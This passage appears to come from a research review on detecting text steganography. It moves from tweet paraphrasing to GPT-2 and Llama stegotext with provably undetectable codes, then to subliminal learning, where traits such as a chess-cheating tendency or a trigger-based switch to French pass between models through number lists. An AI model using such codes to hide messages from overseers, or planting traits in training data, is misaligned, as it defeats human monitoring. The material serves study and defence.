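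That last check helps because CoverTweet usually makes a tweet less probable. In the human-edited data with 4-bit payloads, 91 percent of the changed tweets were less probable than their originals. The database gave no more probable version for 63 percent of the original tweets, compared with 8 percent of the stegotexts. A reader can't make this comparison by eye because it requires calculating the probabilities of a great many possible sentences.

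Even so, the detector performed poorly on single tweets. Wilson measures error as the average of two rates, the share of innocent tweets called suspicious and the share of stegotexts missed, so guessing gives 0.5. On human-edited tweets of the kind the judges had seen, the detector's error was 0.39, or 0.42 without the measurements based on the paraphrase database, compared with about 0.48 for the judges.

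Smaller payloads are even harder to find, partly because many tweets need no change. With a one-bit payload, about half of all tweets already carry the right bit by chance. Someone who detected every change and never flagged a tweet without a message would still miss the messages in those unchanged tweets, and would have an error of 0.25. On human-edited tweets with a one-bit payload, the detector's error was between 0.48 and 0.49.

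The results change when the detector judges an author instead of a single tweet. This method, pooled steganalysis, combines weak evidence from many texts. For each of its measurements, Wilson's detector takes the average, variance, highest value and lowest value over a batch of tweets by the same person.

A simple model shows why this works. Suppose that each tweet receives a suspicion score, and that stegotexts score slightly higher on average than innocent tweets. In the average of n independent scores, the gap between the two kinds stays the same, but the random variation shrinks by a factor of √n. Therefore:

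d′ for n tweets = √n × d′ for one tweet

When CoverTweet hid one bit per tweet without a human editor, the detector's error on single tweets was 0.43, which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.34. For batches of 100 tweets, the formula gives a d′ of 3.4 and an error of about 0.05, lower than the 0.09 Wilson measured.

Human editing made pooling less effective, but it didn't prevent it. Wilson, Blunsom and Ker (2015), in *Detection of Steganographic Techniques on Twitter*, report an error of 0.21 for batches of 100 edited tweets with 4 bits each. The contrast with the people who judged such tweets singly is large:

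| Judge | Tweets per verdict | Error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wilson's human judges | 1 | 0.48 |
| Detector without the paraphrase database | 1 | 0.42 |
| Detector with the paraphrase database | 1 | 0.39 |
| Detector with the paraphrase database | 100 | 0.21 |

The last figure is imprecise because only ten accounts had edited tweets. In the thesis, each test with batches of 100 had about 20 batches to classify, so one mistake changes the error by 0.05. The thesis's results for this payload also range from 0.05 to 0.25, depending on what the sender does with tweets that can't carry the message. Discarding them makes detection easier, because tweets with few possible paraphrases become unusually rare.

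In one batch of five tweets that the detector flagged, CoverTweet had changed "the best" to "the very best" and added "just" in one tweet, changed "thanks" to "thankyou" in another, and changed "boys" to "lads" elsewhere in the batch. Restoring the original wording of either the "very best" tweet or the "thankyou" tweet made the detector classify the batch as innocent, while restoring the others made no difference. A human reader might notice "thankyou", but "the very best" is ordinary English.

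Wilson and colleagues suspect that people can't pool large amounts of slight evidence in this way, but they didn't test this. In the thesis, Wilson speculates that readers might notice an author's repeated use of unusual words, but not small shifts in punctuation or word length. The edited tweets, for example, averaged 11.1 words, up from 10.7.

Wilson's judges would not have been very accurate even if they had perfectly combined the evidence from many tweets. If their 515 correct picks reflected a real d′ of about 0.08, combining 100 tweets this way would raise it to 0.8, and they would be right about 65 percent of the time. Each verdict would take about an hour, because that is how long the judges needed to read 100 tweets.

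Having people read every tweet would be impractical even if they judged each tweet separately. Wilson estimates that reading all of Twitter would take about 600,000 people, and their accuracy on single tweets would be indistinguishable from guessing. To pool evidence across an author's tweets, they would also have to reread the older ones whenever a new one appeared.

### When the sender makes fewer changes

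The detector succeeded partly because the sender was careless, hiding a fixed number of bits in each usable tweet even when this required a conspicuous change. Wilson therefore tested a more careful sender, who spread the message over many tweets and preferred the changes that disturbed the language least. Wilson and Ker (2016) published part of this work in *Avoiding detection on twitter*. They simulated an ideal version of the method, so a working system would probably be somewhat easier to detect.

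In the simulation, a sender who hid an average of one bit per tweet had to change only 11 to 24 percent of the human-edited tweets, depending on the measure of disturbance. The detector did little better than guessing until it had batches of 50 or 100 tweets. Pooling also worked without human editing, but less well. At one bit per tweet and 1,000 tweets per batch, it raised the detector's error from 0.05 to 0.22 even with the crudest measure of disturbance.

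The edited tweets may have seemed safe partly because the detector had too few training examples. To check this, Wilson reversed the sender's preferences, so that the simulation chose the allowed changes that disturbed the text most. The detector's error then fell to as low as 0.16 for batches of 50. This shows that the detector could recognize some human-edited stegotext, and that choosing changes carefully helped conceal the payload.

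Wilson didn't repeat the test with human judges but assumes that they would still fail in most cases. That assumption seems safe because the average payload was now one or two bits per tweet, compared with four in the sorting task, and most of the tweets were unchanged.

Pooling evidence across texts still limits how much a careful sender can hide. Under the square root law, the payload a sender can hide at a given risk grows roughly with the square root of the number of texts. If 100 tweets can safely carry 20 bits, 400 tweets can carry about 40, not 80. Wilson and Ker observed this pattern in their simulated tweets. A sender who hides the same amount in every tweet therefore becomes easier to detect over time, but only for someone who pools the evidence.

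## Messages hidden in text from early neural models

Between 2017 and 2020, researchers moved from altering human sentences to having a neural network write the whole text, letting the hidden message guide its choice of words. This raised the embedding rate from a few bits per tweet to a bit or more per word. The networks wrote poorly by current standards, leaving many flaws for readers to notice. Three studies from this period asked people to judge the results. In all three, people had written the texts without hidden messages, so judges may have been detecting machine writing rather than the hidden message.

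### Real and generated tweets

In *Detecting Steganography*, a project report from the Swiss university EPFL, Lagarde (2018) tested a modified version of a 2017 system that Yan and colleagues regard as a milestone in neural stegotext. A network trained on 75 million tweets writes new ones. The program splits its vocabulary at random into two groups, and the payload determines which group each word must come from. The network then picks the most probable word in that group. If the best-fitting word is in the other group, the network has to use one that fits less well, and the tweet can go wrong there. Lagarde also let the network finish each tweet after the payload had run out, because a tweet that breaks off is easy to recognize.

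Lagarde prepared three sets of 40 tweets, each with 20 real tweets and 20 generated ones that carried a payload, and asked 49 people aged 19 to 63 to label every tweet as real or generated. They labeled 60 percent of the tweets correctly overall and 49 percent of the generated ones. Lagarde had defined the ideal result for the system as 50 percent on both measures, and called these figures close to it.

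They are further from it than they look. The 49 percent is a hit rate, and it would mean guessing only if participants had also called about 49 percent of the real tweets generated. Half of the tweets were real, so the overall accuracy is the average of the accuracy on each kind. For 49 percent and an unknown figure to average 60 percent, the unknown figure must be about 71 percent. Participants therefore called only 29 percent of the real tweets generated, and

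d′ = z(0.49) − z(0.29) ≈ −0.03 − (−0.55) ≈ 0.5

This ability is modest, about the same as in the Czech experiment when people learned the right answer after each pair, but it is better than guessing. Participants were reluctant to call a tweet generated, so the hit rate alone made them seem unable to tell the difference.

The result also seems too large to be luck. The same calculation gives a d′ between about 0.3 and 0.8 for each of the three sets. Many people judged the same tweets, so their verdicts aren't independent. But even if each of the 120 tweets counted only once, an accuracy of 60 percent would be slightly more than two standard errors above 50. Some participants didn't use Twitter, and some couldn't read the tweets that were in Spanish, so a group of Twitter users who read Spanish might have done better.

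Detection rates varied widely between tweets. Participants recognized a generated tweet containing "4 people followed me and 4 % by // by" 87 percent of the time. Nobody recognized one that read "I'm giving up...", which is short, common and complete. An average over such different tweets is a poor guide to how well a careful sender could avoid detection by discarding the bad ones, as Wilson did when editing CoverTweet's output.

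Lagarde also trained fastText, a simple text classifier, on 60,000 tweets, keeping 15 percent of them back for testing. It was right 70 percent of the time overall and 80 percent of the time on generated tweets with a payload. The report's conclusion is that the system is hard for people to detect but easy for a machine. Lagarde ran a further test that changes this picture, in which the same network wrote tweets without any payload. The classifier still recognized 66 percent of them. The false-alarm rates below follow from the published accuracies in the same way as before:

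| Judge | Generated tweets | Generated tweets called generated | Real tweets called generated | d′ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 49 people | With payload | 49% | 29% | 0.5 |
| fastText | With payload | 80% | 41% | 1.1 |
| fastText | Without payload | 66% | 33% | 0.9 |

The classifier was therefore mostly detecting machine authorship. Its hit rate rose by 14 points when the tweets carried a payload, but its false-alarm rate also rose by about 8 points, and overall accuracy rose by only 3. Allowing up to two bits per word instead of one made no clear further difference (68 percent overall accuracy). Lagarde suspected that the classifier relied partly on the length of tweets and on how often they contained links or retweet marks. A person who sees 40 tweets is unlikely to notice that links are slightly too common.

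*Provably Secure Generative Linguistic Steganography* (2021) distinguishes the gap between human text and the model's text from the gap between the model's ordinary text and its stegotext. Only the second gap comes from the payload. Lagarde measured both gaps for the classifier but not for people, because no participant saw generated tweets without a payload. The participants' d′ of 0.5 could therefore come entirely from recognizing clumsy machine-written text. Wilson's judges, who saw no machine-written tweets, had a d′ below 0.1.

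### Likely next sentences

Ziegler and colleagues used a model that wrote much better text, a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with 345 million parameters. Crowd workers read the first three sentences of a news story and judged whether another sentence was a likely continuation. The researchers asked them to consider whether the continuation made sense in the article, whether its facts were correct and whether it was grammatical.

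The test used 80 sentences from each of eleven sources. One source was the journalists' own next sentences. The other ten were different settings of three methods for encoding a payload, including two borrowed from data compression, Huffman coding and arithmetic coding. At 1 bit per word, workers accepted stegotext from these two methods about as often as the journalists' sentences, with no statistically significant difference. But with only 80 sentences per source, the test could easily have missed a real difference of 10 percentage points, so this result doesn't show that the stegotext was indistinguishable from the journalists' sentences. Acceptance fell as the embedding rate rose, though it stayed above 50 percent up to about 3 bits per word.

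Raising the embedding rate tends to make text less plausible, because a predictable choice conveys little. Picking a word that had a probability of one sixteenth conveys 4 bits, compared with 1 bit for the even choice after "Once". Ziegler and colleagues controlled this trade-off mainly through temperature, a setting that makes a model choose its most probable words more often when it is lowered. Arithmetic coding hid about 1 bit per word at a temperature of 0.4 and about 4 at 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

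GPT-2's text often stopped fitting the context when it used less predictable words. One of the paper's samples continues a story about an artist who paints volunteers so that they blend into landscapes. The stegotext adds that the volunteers are "drugged and disoriented after their arrival". In another sample, a golfer has withdrawn from the Masters tournament, but someone in the continuation says "my race went well". The third encoding method, which uses random groups of words as Lagarde's system did, produced outright nonsense, such as a patient who "went into a vegetas mode".

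Readers can notice strange sentences, but with arithmetic coding the payload probably didn't cause the strangeness. The method draws words with the same probabilities that the model would use at that setting, so GPT-2 at a temperature of 1.0 would have written equally strange sentences with nothing hidden in them, and workers would have rejected those just as often. Ziegler and colleagues couldn't check this because none of their eleven sources was ordinary GPT-2 text. With the random groups, by contrast, the payload does force the model away from the word it would have chosen.

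A year later, Shen, Ji and Han asked crowd workers almost the same question about stegotext from their own system. The system refines arithmetic coding by adjusting the number of candidate words at each step. They used 100 news stories and compared the output of nine settings of three methods with the journalists' own continuations. Workers accepted 51 percent of the new system's stegotexts and 67 percent of the journalists' continuations.

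Shen and colleagues describe the 51 percent as the share of stegotexts that can fool an eavesdropper. The 67 percent is a better benchmark, since it is roughly the highest that any text could score in this test. If rejecting a sentence counts as calling it suspicious, the hit rate is 49 percent and the false-alarm rate 33 percent, which gives a d′ of about 0.4. This is close to the EPFL result, although the question was different and the system hid over 4 bits per word. The 16-point gap is only slightly larger than the margin of error for 100 sentences of each kind.

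According to their comments, the workers rejected stegotexts mostly because of factual errors. In one of the paper's examples, the stegotext continues a passage about George Washington's career in the Revolutionary War with a sentence about Confederate troops, who fought in a war eighty years later. A reader who knows some American history will notice the mistake, but it has no connection with the hidden message, a Reddit comment about drugs.

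### Why a plausibility test can't find a payload

In another example, Ziegler and colleagues gave GPT-2 one introduction, about the North Korean leader Kim Jong Il, and hid a different message in each of two continuations. One message warns that a supposed friend is a stalker, and the other gives directions to a safe and the code to open it. Both continuations are fairly fluent and contain invented history, but GPT-2 also invents history when its text carries no message. Nothing in the wording would help a reader tell which message is in which text, or whether either text contains one.

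When workers in these tests reject a sentence, they have found a bad sentence, which is evidence of a hidden message only if bad sentences are more common in stegotext than in covertext from the same model at the same settings. Both studies instead compared stegotext with the work of journalists, who seldom make basic historical errors.

An accepted sentence is no more informative, because the question didn't mention hidden messages. Nobody knows how the same workers would have answered if told that half the sentences carried a message.

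The results also depend on how well the model writes. A better model makes fewer factual errors, so reviewers would accept more of its stegotext in this test even if the hiding method stayed the same. The figures of 51 and 67 percent therefore mainly reflect what GPT-2 could do in 2020. They are a poor guide to stegotext from a current model, which rarely makes such errors in a single sentence of news.

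### When likely words give a text away

In Ziegler and colleagues' results with arithmetic coding, workers were most easily satisfied at 1 bit per word and a temperature of 0.4. But the text came closest to the model's normal statistics, as measured by KL divergence, at about 4 bits per word and a temperature of 1.0, so the setting that best satisfied workers left a clearer trace for software to detect.

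This conflict also exists in text without a payload. Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, had a larger version of GPT-2 write passages in three ways. They trained a classifier to separate each kind from human text, and gave the same task to university students who had first practised on ten examples. On passages of 192 tokens, with guessing at 50 percent, the results were:

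| How GPT-2 chose each word | Students right | Classifier right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From the 40 most probable words | 64% | 88% |
| From the most probable words, up to 96 percent of the total probability | 77% | 81% |
| From all words | 71% | 79% |

The students did worst on the text that the classifier detected most easily. Improbable words lead to contradictions and changes of subject, which people notice. One passage described Atlanta as the "information hub of the nation's capital". Restricting the model to the 40 most likely words at each step prevents many of these errors, but it makes common words too common. About 80 percent of passages written this way began with one of 500 words, whereas it took at least 1,100 words to cover the same share of human passages. Each opening is normal on its own, so the excess appears only in a count of many passages. The classifier in effect made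 such a count when it trained on 250,000 passages of each kind.

More recent models show the same pattern. Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *The Truncation Blind Spot*, compared human writing with the predictions of five open models from GPT-2 to Llama 3. People usually chose the word that the model ranked first or second, but occasionally chose one ranked so low that the average rank was between 50 and 155. About 18 percent of the words people used were outside the model's top 10, and 8 percent were outside its top 50, so a model restricted to those lists could not have produced them. The study also tested classifiers on a larger set of 1.8 million generated texts, using only how predictable and how varied each text was. Given one human text and one machine text, the classifiers would rank the machine's as more machine-like about 97 percent of the time.

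This study also suggests that readers like predictable text only up to a point. Beam search, which looks for the most probable wording of a whole passage and tends to repeat itself, was the easiest method to detect. Readers also gave it the lowest average rating of any method, 2.00 out of 5, compared with 3.26 for human text. Across 300 rated texts, readers' quality ratings had almost no relation to the classifier's scores for how machine-like the texts were (a correlation of 0.10, which could be chance). Readers seem to prefer text that is predictable enough to avoid blunders but not monotonous, and this may not be the text that software classifies as normal.

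Text carrying a hidden message can look less natural to readers while becoming statistically closer to human writing. This is called the perceptual-statistical imperceptibility conflict, or Psic effect. Lin and colleagues observed it in several older systems and credit the finding to a 2021 paper by Zhongliang Yang and others. When they raised the embedding rate of Ziegler and colleagues' method from 1.9 to 3.1 bits per word, the text became less predictable, with perplexity rising from 10.4 to 16.7. Yet its statistical distance from real film reviews fell from 0.236 to 0.204 on a measure related to KL divergence. At about 2.5 bits per word, three detectors distinguished this method's output from human reviews with 85 to 92 percent accuracy. In Ziegler and colleagues' own test, readers had accepted news sentences with similar payloads more than half the time.

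Another system in Lin and colleagues' comparison produced the sentence "Richian is condemned to discover the facts that blackmails people through them." No reader would take this for good English, but the system's text was statistically closer to the real reviews than text from Ziegler and colleagues' method. A language model standing in for human judges chose Lin and colleagues' sentences over this system's by about seven to one, and over those from Ziegler and colleagues' method by only about two to one.

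Stegotext is harder for machines to detect when it uses each word about as often as the covertexts do. Lin and colleagues infer that it also becomes harder to detect as it becomes more chaotic, but this holds only when the text was too orderly to begin with. In Shen and colleagues' measurements on news text, a higher embedding rate brought Huffman coding closer to the model's own statistics, with KL divergence falling from 1.0 at 2.4 bits per word to 0.4 at 4.2 bits. For the method with random groups, KL divergence rose from 1.9 at 1 bit per word to 2.7 at 3 bits, so its text became both more chaotic and easier to detect.

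Lin and colleagues used reviews written by people as covertexts. Yang and Ling (2019), in *Linguistic Steganography by Sampling-based Language Generation*, instead compared stegotext with ordinary short stories from the same model. They trained two kinds of classifier on 5,000 ordinary stories and 5,000 stegotexts, and repeated this at many embedding rates.

With arithmetic coding, both classifiers were least accurate, at just over 50 percent, when the stegotext carried 1.45 bits per word. At that point the temperature was 0.8, the same as for the ordinary stories. Detection was easier when the text hid more than this, and also when it hid less, because the lower temperature made the stories more predictable than the model's usual ones. A sender who reduced the payload to make the text read more smoothly would therefore have made it easier to detect. Much less predictable text was also easy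 to detect. A cruder code that hid 3 bits per word gave a perplexity of 79, compared with 18 for ordinary stories, and the classifiers classified more than 98 percent of the test stories correctly.

Yang and Ling also showed crowd workers 80 pairs of stories written from the same prompts, one ordinary and one carrying 1.45 hidden bits per word. Ten people said which story was better, based on relevance, naturalness and fluency. They preferred the stegotext 46 percent of the time and the ordinary story 41 percent of the time, and had no preference in the remaining cases. The difference was not significant. The workers weren't looking for hidden messages, and probably wouldn't have found any if they had been, since classifiers could only guess on stories of the same kind. Readability and statistical concealment no longer conflicted here, because the stegotext used the same settings as the ordinary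 text. According to Yan and colleagues, researchers began to replace such test results with mathematical guarantees in 2021, and some later codes leave the model's distribution exactly unchanged.

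## Payloads that leave a reader nothing to see

Newer codes that leave the model's probabilities exactly unchanged produce stegotext with the same flaws as the model's other output, at the same rates. Noticing a flaw therefore doesn't help a reader tell whether the text carries a payload.

The difference from older codes is clearest when the next word is almost certain. Yan and Murawaki (2026), in *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding*, give an example where that word is "coli", as in *E. coli*. Huffman coding assigns "coli" the code 0 and the alternatives codes that begin with 1. Half of all random messages have a 1 at that point, so half of the stegotexts would contain some other word, and many readers would notice. A code that preserves the probabilities produces "coli" as often as the model normally does. That word then carries almost no payload, and the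 rest of the message has to be encoded where the model has more than one likely next word.

A language model normally picks each word using random numbers. If "upon" and "I" are equally likely after "Once", the software draws a number between 0 and 1 and writes "upon" if the number is below one half. The newer codes replace these draws with numbers that depend on the message and a secret key but look random to anyone without the key, so each word appears as often as before.

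### A limit on every judge

KL divergence measures how far the stegotexts as a group differ from the model's ordinary texts:

KL = Σ P(x) ln(P(x) / Q(x))

P(x) is the probability of the text x when the sender hides a message, Q(x) is its probability when the model writes normally, and the sum covers all possible texts. With the natural logarithm, the result is in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Christian Cachin proposed in 1998 that a system is perfectly secure if the result is zero, a definition that *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024) restates. Wang and Moulin write in *Perfectly Secure Steganography* that no statistical test can then reliably detect the message.

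If the KL divergence is small but not zero, it still limits how well anyone can do. Suppose a judge calls certain texts suspicious and all others innocent. The hit rate is the total probability of the suspicious texts under P, and the false-alarm rate is their total probability under Q. The gap between the two rates is largest if the judge calls a text suspicious exactly when P gives it a higher probability than Q. This largest possible gap is the total variation distance. Pinsker's inequality connects it to KL divergence in nats:

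hit rate − false-alarm rate ≤ total variation distance ≤ √(KL/2)

The second step has a short proof. Sorting texts into two piles, suspicious and innocent, discards information, so the KL divergence between the piles can't exceed that between the texts. With a hit rate h and a false-alarm rate f, the divergence between the piles is

h ln(h/f) + (1 − h) ln((1 − h)/(1 − f))

This is at least 2(h − f)². Both expressions and their slopes with respect to h are zero at h = f, and their difference has second derivative 1/(h(1 − h)) − 4, which is never negative because h(1 − h) is at most 1/4. So (h − f)² is at most KL/2, whichever texts the judge picks.

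If a faulty code made "upon" follow "Once" 60 percent of the time instead of 50, the KL divergence would be about 0.0201 nats. The formula would then limit the gap between a judge's hit rate and false-alarm rate to 10.03 percentage points. The best a judge could do is call every "upon" suspicious, which would give a hit rate of 60 percent and a false-alarm rate of 50 percent, a gap just under the limit.

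Ziegler and colleagues measured a KL divergence of 4×10⁻⁸ nats for arithmetic coding with GPT-2's unaltered probabilities. If that figure applies to a whole text, the rate at which a reviewer flags stegotexts can exceed the rate for ordinary texts by at most √(2×10⁻⁸), or about 0.014 percentage points. A reviewer who flags 50 percent of ordinary texts, however experienced, could then flag at most 50.014 percent of stegotexts. If the figure is per word, a twenty-word sentence has twenty times the divergence, and the limit rises to about 0.063 points.

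The limit also applies to pooled steganalysis, in which a judge examines many texts together. A batch of n independent texts has n times the divergence of one text, so the limit grows with √n. At 4×10⁻⁸ nats per text, it reaches 10 percentage points at about 500,000 texts. If the divergence is exactly zero, pooling texts does not help the judge.

Software can fall short of this ideal. Yan and Murawaki tested arithmetic coding on GPT-2 and measured an average divergence of 0.00195 bits per token, which they attribute to rounding. Their 128-bit messages took about 22 tokens at this method's rate, so the divergence for a whole text is about 0.03 nats and the limit is about 12 points. Known detectors may not come close to that limit. Yan and Murawaki's own method adds a fresh random shift at each word and has a divergence of zero.

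### What a reader can still notice

The limit applies to comparisons between stegotext and ordinary text from the same model, given the same prompt and settings. Even a perfect code doesn't change how much the model's writing differs from human writing.

If the warden expects letters from a person, signs that a machine wrote them can give the sender away. Yan and Murawaki sampled from their models' whole vocabulary at a temperature of 1.0, and students in a study by Ippolito and colleagues could often tell GPT-2 passages generated that way from human ones. A reader might also notice that a text doesn't fit where it was posted, such as a machine's continuation of a news story on a gardening forum. These are reasonable grounds for suspicion, but they concern who wrote the text and where it appeared, not whether it carries a payload.

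The end of a text can be another clue. Yan and Murawaki's program stops writing as soon as the message is complete, which may be in the middle of a sentence. For their automated tests, they cut the covertexts to the same lengths as the stegotexts, so the classifiers couldn't use this clue. Outside such tests, a model usually finishes its answer, so a reader could notice one that breaks off.

A high embedding rate no longer makes the writing worse. Yan and Murawaki's code hid 5.93 bits per token in text from GPT-2 and 3.57 in text from Llama-2-7B, a newer model whose next word is more predictable. Both rates were about as high as the unpredictability of the model's output allows. The median perplexity of GPT-2's stegotexts was 82.8, compared with 81.1 for ordinary text. For Llama-2-7B, the figures were 75.2 and 75.0.

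### Security that depends on a key

Zero KL divergence protects a message even from a warden with unlimited computing power, but it requires truly random numbers. In practice, sender and recipient share a short key, and a pseudo-random generator expands it into as many random-looking numbers as they need. A warden with unlimited time could try every key until a meaningful message came out, which for a 128-bit key would take up to about 3×10³⁸ attempts.

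Cryptographers therefore use a weaker definition that considers only judges with realistic computing power. For every such judge, the gap between hit rate and false-alarm rate must be negligible, meaning it shrinks faster than any inverse power of the key's length as the key gets longer. Yan and Murawaki argue that their code meets this definition because a judge who could detect the payload could also distinguish the generator's numbers from truly random ones, which a good generator prevents. They argue only informally that ending the text when the message is complete gives a judge no usable advantage.

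In *Undetectable Steganography for Language Models*, Zamir (2024) lets the judge send prompts to both the ordinary model and the one that hides payloads, as often as time permits, and choose each prompt after seeing the earlier answers. If the key alone determined every choice, the judge could detect the hiding by repeating a prompt and getting the same answer every time. Zamir's method therefore begins each answer with ordinary random choices and starts hiding the payload only once the answer has become unpredictable enough. As a result, it can't hide a payload in a short or nearly predetermined answer.

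In Zamir's example, Llama 2 writes an email that a student means to send anonymously, asking a professor for an easier exam. Part of the email encodes the initials "OZ" in 10 bits, which anyone with the key can recover without knowing the prompt. A suspicious reader might notice the slightly odd phrase "some relaxation of the latter may be in order", but Llama 2 would have written it just as often without a payload. Zamir adapted the method from a watermark that also preserves the model's probabilities.

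The difference between the two kinds of security hardly matters to a human reviewer, since nobody can test 10³⁸ keys by reading. A reviewer who has the key, however, can extract the message.

### A test with three evaluators

Yan and Murawaki also tested their code on people. They mixed 250 stegotexts with 250 covertexts and asked three evaluators whether each text was "machine-generated with embedded hidden information". They report results for three models: GPT-2 and two from Meta, OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B. The false-alarm rates below follow from the published accuracies and hit rates:

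| Model | Stegotexts called suspicious | Covertexts called suspicious | Accuracy | d′ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 47.2% | 51.6% | 47.8% | −0.1 |
| OPT-1.3B | 41.2% | 48.0% | 46.6% | −0.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 52.4% | 51.2% | 50.6% | 0.0 |

For two of the models, the evaluators suspected covertexts slightly more often than stegotexts, which looks like chance. The percentages are consistent with one verdict per text, and with 500 verdicts, even the lowest accuracy is only about 1.5 standard errors below 50 percent. For the three models together, the hit rate was 3 points below the false-alarm rate, with a margin of error of about 5 points, which leaves little room for real skill even though the test was small.

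The paper doesn't specify where the covertexts in this test came from. In the automated tests, they were random samples from the same model, each continuing the first ten words of a web page. If the evaluators saw the same kind of covertext, it was a fair test of payload detection. If people had written the covertexts, the evaluators could have succeeded just by recognizing machine-written text, an approach the question's wording also encourages. Their failure suggests that a machine wrote the covertexts too, but doesn't prove it, because readers often fail to recognize short machine-written texts.

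If the covertexts did come from the same model, the result is better evidence about the code than about the evaluators. The mathematics then implies that anyone without the key will score about 50 percent, including professional editors and people who read GPT-2's output every day. A much lower or higher score would have suggested a fault in the software or the test. Wilson's judges could in principle have noticed something, because CoverTweet changed the statistics of the tweets, so their failure was evidence of what people can detect.

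Yan and Murawaki trained three classifiers on thousands of examples from each model, and accuracy ranged from 47.7 to 52.6 percent. These results don't fit their comment that statistical classifiers already outperform people at this task because they can combine subtle cues, although that is often true of other codes.

### A message in an unchanged text

A sender can also leave an existing text unchanged and instead alter the model that the recipient uses to read it, as in *A Content-Preserving Secure Linguistic Steganography*. The recipient covers up a word, has the model guess it, and writes down a 0 if the first guess matches the text or a 1 if it doesn't. The sender trains the model beforehand until its guesses for the chosen text produce the message's bits. A sentence containing "discover" can convey a 0 with one model and a 1 with another, but a reader sees "discover" either way. The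 paper reports that recipients recovered every message.

Nobody can find such a payload by reading, because the stegotext and the covertext are the same text. A judge who follows a consistent rule must give both the same verdict, so the hit rate equals the false-alarm rate. Asking how natural the text looks doesn't help either, because the answer would be the same for both.

But it is debatable whether the text carries the payload at all. Without the specially trained model, it contains no more information about the message than any other text. The method resembles a book code, in which the sender points to words in a published book and the book reveals nothing. A human reviewer therefore can't rule out a hidden message by checking the text alone. The recipient still has to obtain the right model, though, and a warden may find that delivery more suspicious than an ordinary letter.

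### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

Subliminal learning is stranger because nobody means to send a message. Alex Cloud and colleagues first described it in 2025 and published their results in *Nature* in April 2026. They gave one model, the teacher, a trait such as a preference for owls, then had it write lists of numbers such as "285, 574, 384". They removed everything except correctly formatted numbers and trained a second model, the student, on the lists, without any mention of owls.

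According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students still named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for students whose teacher had no favourite. The experiment also worked with computer code instead of numbers. Students also picked up harmful tendencies from a teacher's numbers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

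In this experiment, the "payload" is a trait, and training takes the place of decoding. The researchers chose the trait, but nobody worked out a code or selected numbers to convey it. The usual prompt in these experiments does include an instruction for the teacher to imbue its answers with its love for the animal, which could count as an instruction to send something. But Cloud and colleagues also found the effect with teachers that had acquired their trait through training, so it doesn't depend on that instruction. Someone could still exploit the effect by planting such data where others will train on it.

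The transfer works best when teacher and student come from the same base model, the model before any special training. Brodsky's *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other* reports that lists from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano changed another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but had no effect on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Cloud and colleagues also argue mathematically that if the two models start out identical, even one small training step on the teacher's output moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the output is about. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) traces most of the effect to a single steering vector, a fixed pattern added to the model's internal activity.

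Later experiments have reproduced the effect, but not reliably. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that a prompted preference passed to the student in only one of four models, and that the method failed with a more complex statement, "AI is superior to humans". Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect largely disappeared if the instructions at the start of the conversation differed between training and testing. One student named the wolf 50 percent of the time with matching instructions and 13 percent of the time without them, close to the 9 percent of an untrained student.

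Nief and colleagues also found no transfer when they retrained the whole model instead of using LoRA, a common shortcut that trains only a small set of added weights. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, show that this depends on the amount of data. They trained students on 25,800 lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats. The fully retrained student named the cat 3 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for the student with the smallest LoRA addition. With 500,000 lists, full retraining also transferred the preference strongly.

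The same 25,800 lists can have almost no effect or a very large one, depending on how someone later trains on them, so a reviewer would be wrong to treat the payload as a fixed property of the lists. As with the unchanged text, the effect depends partly on the model that receives the data.

The traits can also be more consequential than a favourite animal. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) gave a teacher model a tendency to cheat at chess by tampering with the game, then had it write 100,000 lists of numbers. Students trained on these lists tried to cheat in 58.3 percent of games, compared with 10.9 percent for the original model. In another experiment, the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its lists contained no names or French, but a student trained on them responded in French to 23.5 percent of prompts with female names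 and to none with male names.

### What inspection finds

Cloud and colleagues checked some of their training examples by hand, and Brodsky reports that even the examples they verified as neutral passed on the trait. This is unsurprising with numbers, because nobody has a feeling for what a natural list of random numbers looks like or which numbers an owl lover might prefer. The amount of data also makes checking harder. At the 36 seconds Wilson's judges took per tweet, reading 10,000 lists would take 100 hours.

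Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, used ordinary sentences, in which a reader would have a better chance of noticing something. They prompted GPT-4.1 nano to love an animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects, such as microscopes. They kept only the paraphrases that a language model scored as most faithful, and removed any with words related to the animal. Training on the rest raised a student model's preference for dolphins by 19.1 percentage points and for eagles by 11.1. The increases for elephants and wolves were under 3 points, and the increase for owls could have been due to chance.

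The effect was just as strong when the sentences insulted the animal. One of the originals calls dolphins "vicious bullies". A teacher model that preferred dolphins paraphrased sentences like this, and its student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points. A second language model checked samples of the accepted paraphrases and rejected 1 to 2 percent of those about disliked animals. Gisler and colleagues read the rejected paraphrases and found seven that softened or reversed an insult to dolphins, about 0.3 percent of the sample. They also looked for words that might reveal the teacher's preference. "Wave" appeared five times in this teacher's paraphrases and once in those from a teacher without a favourite, but each use made sense in context, for example in a sentence about sound.

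These checks make it unlikely that obvious hints explain the result, but they don't measure how well people can detect the trait. People read mainly the paraphrases that a model had already flagged, and Gisler and colleagues acknowledge that there was no broader human validation. In a direct test, similar to Wilson's sorting task, judges would read paraphrases from both kinds of teacher and try to pick out those from the dolphin-loving one.

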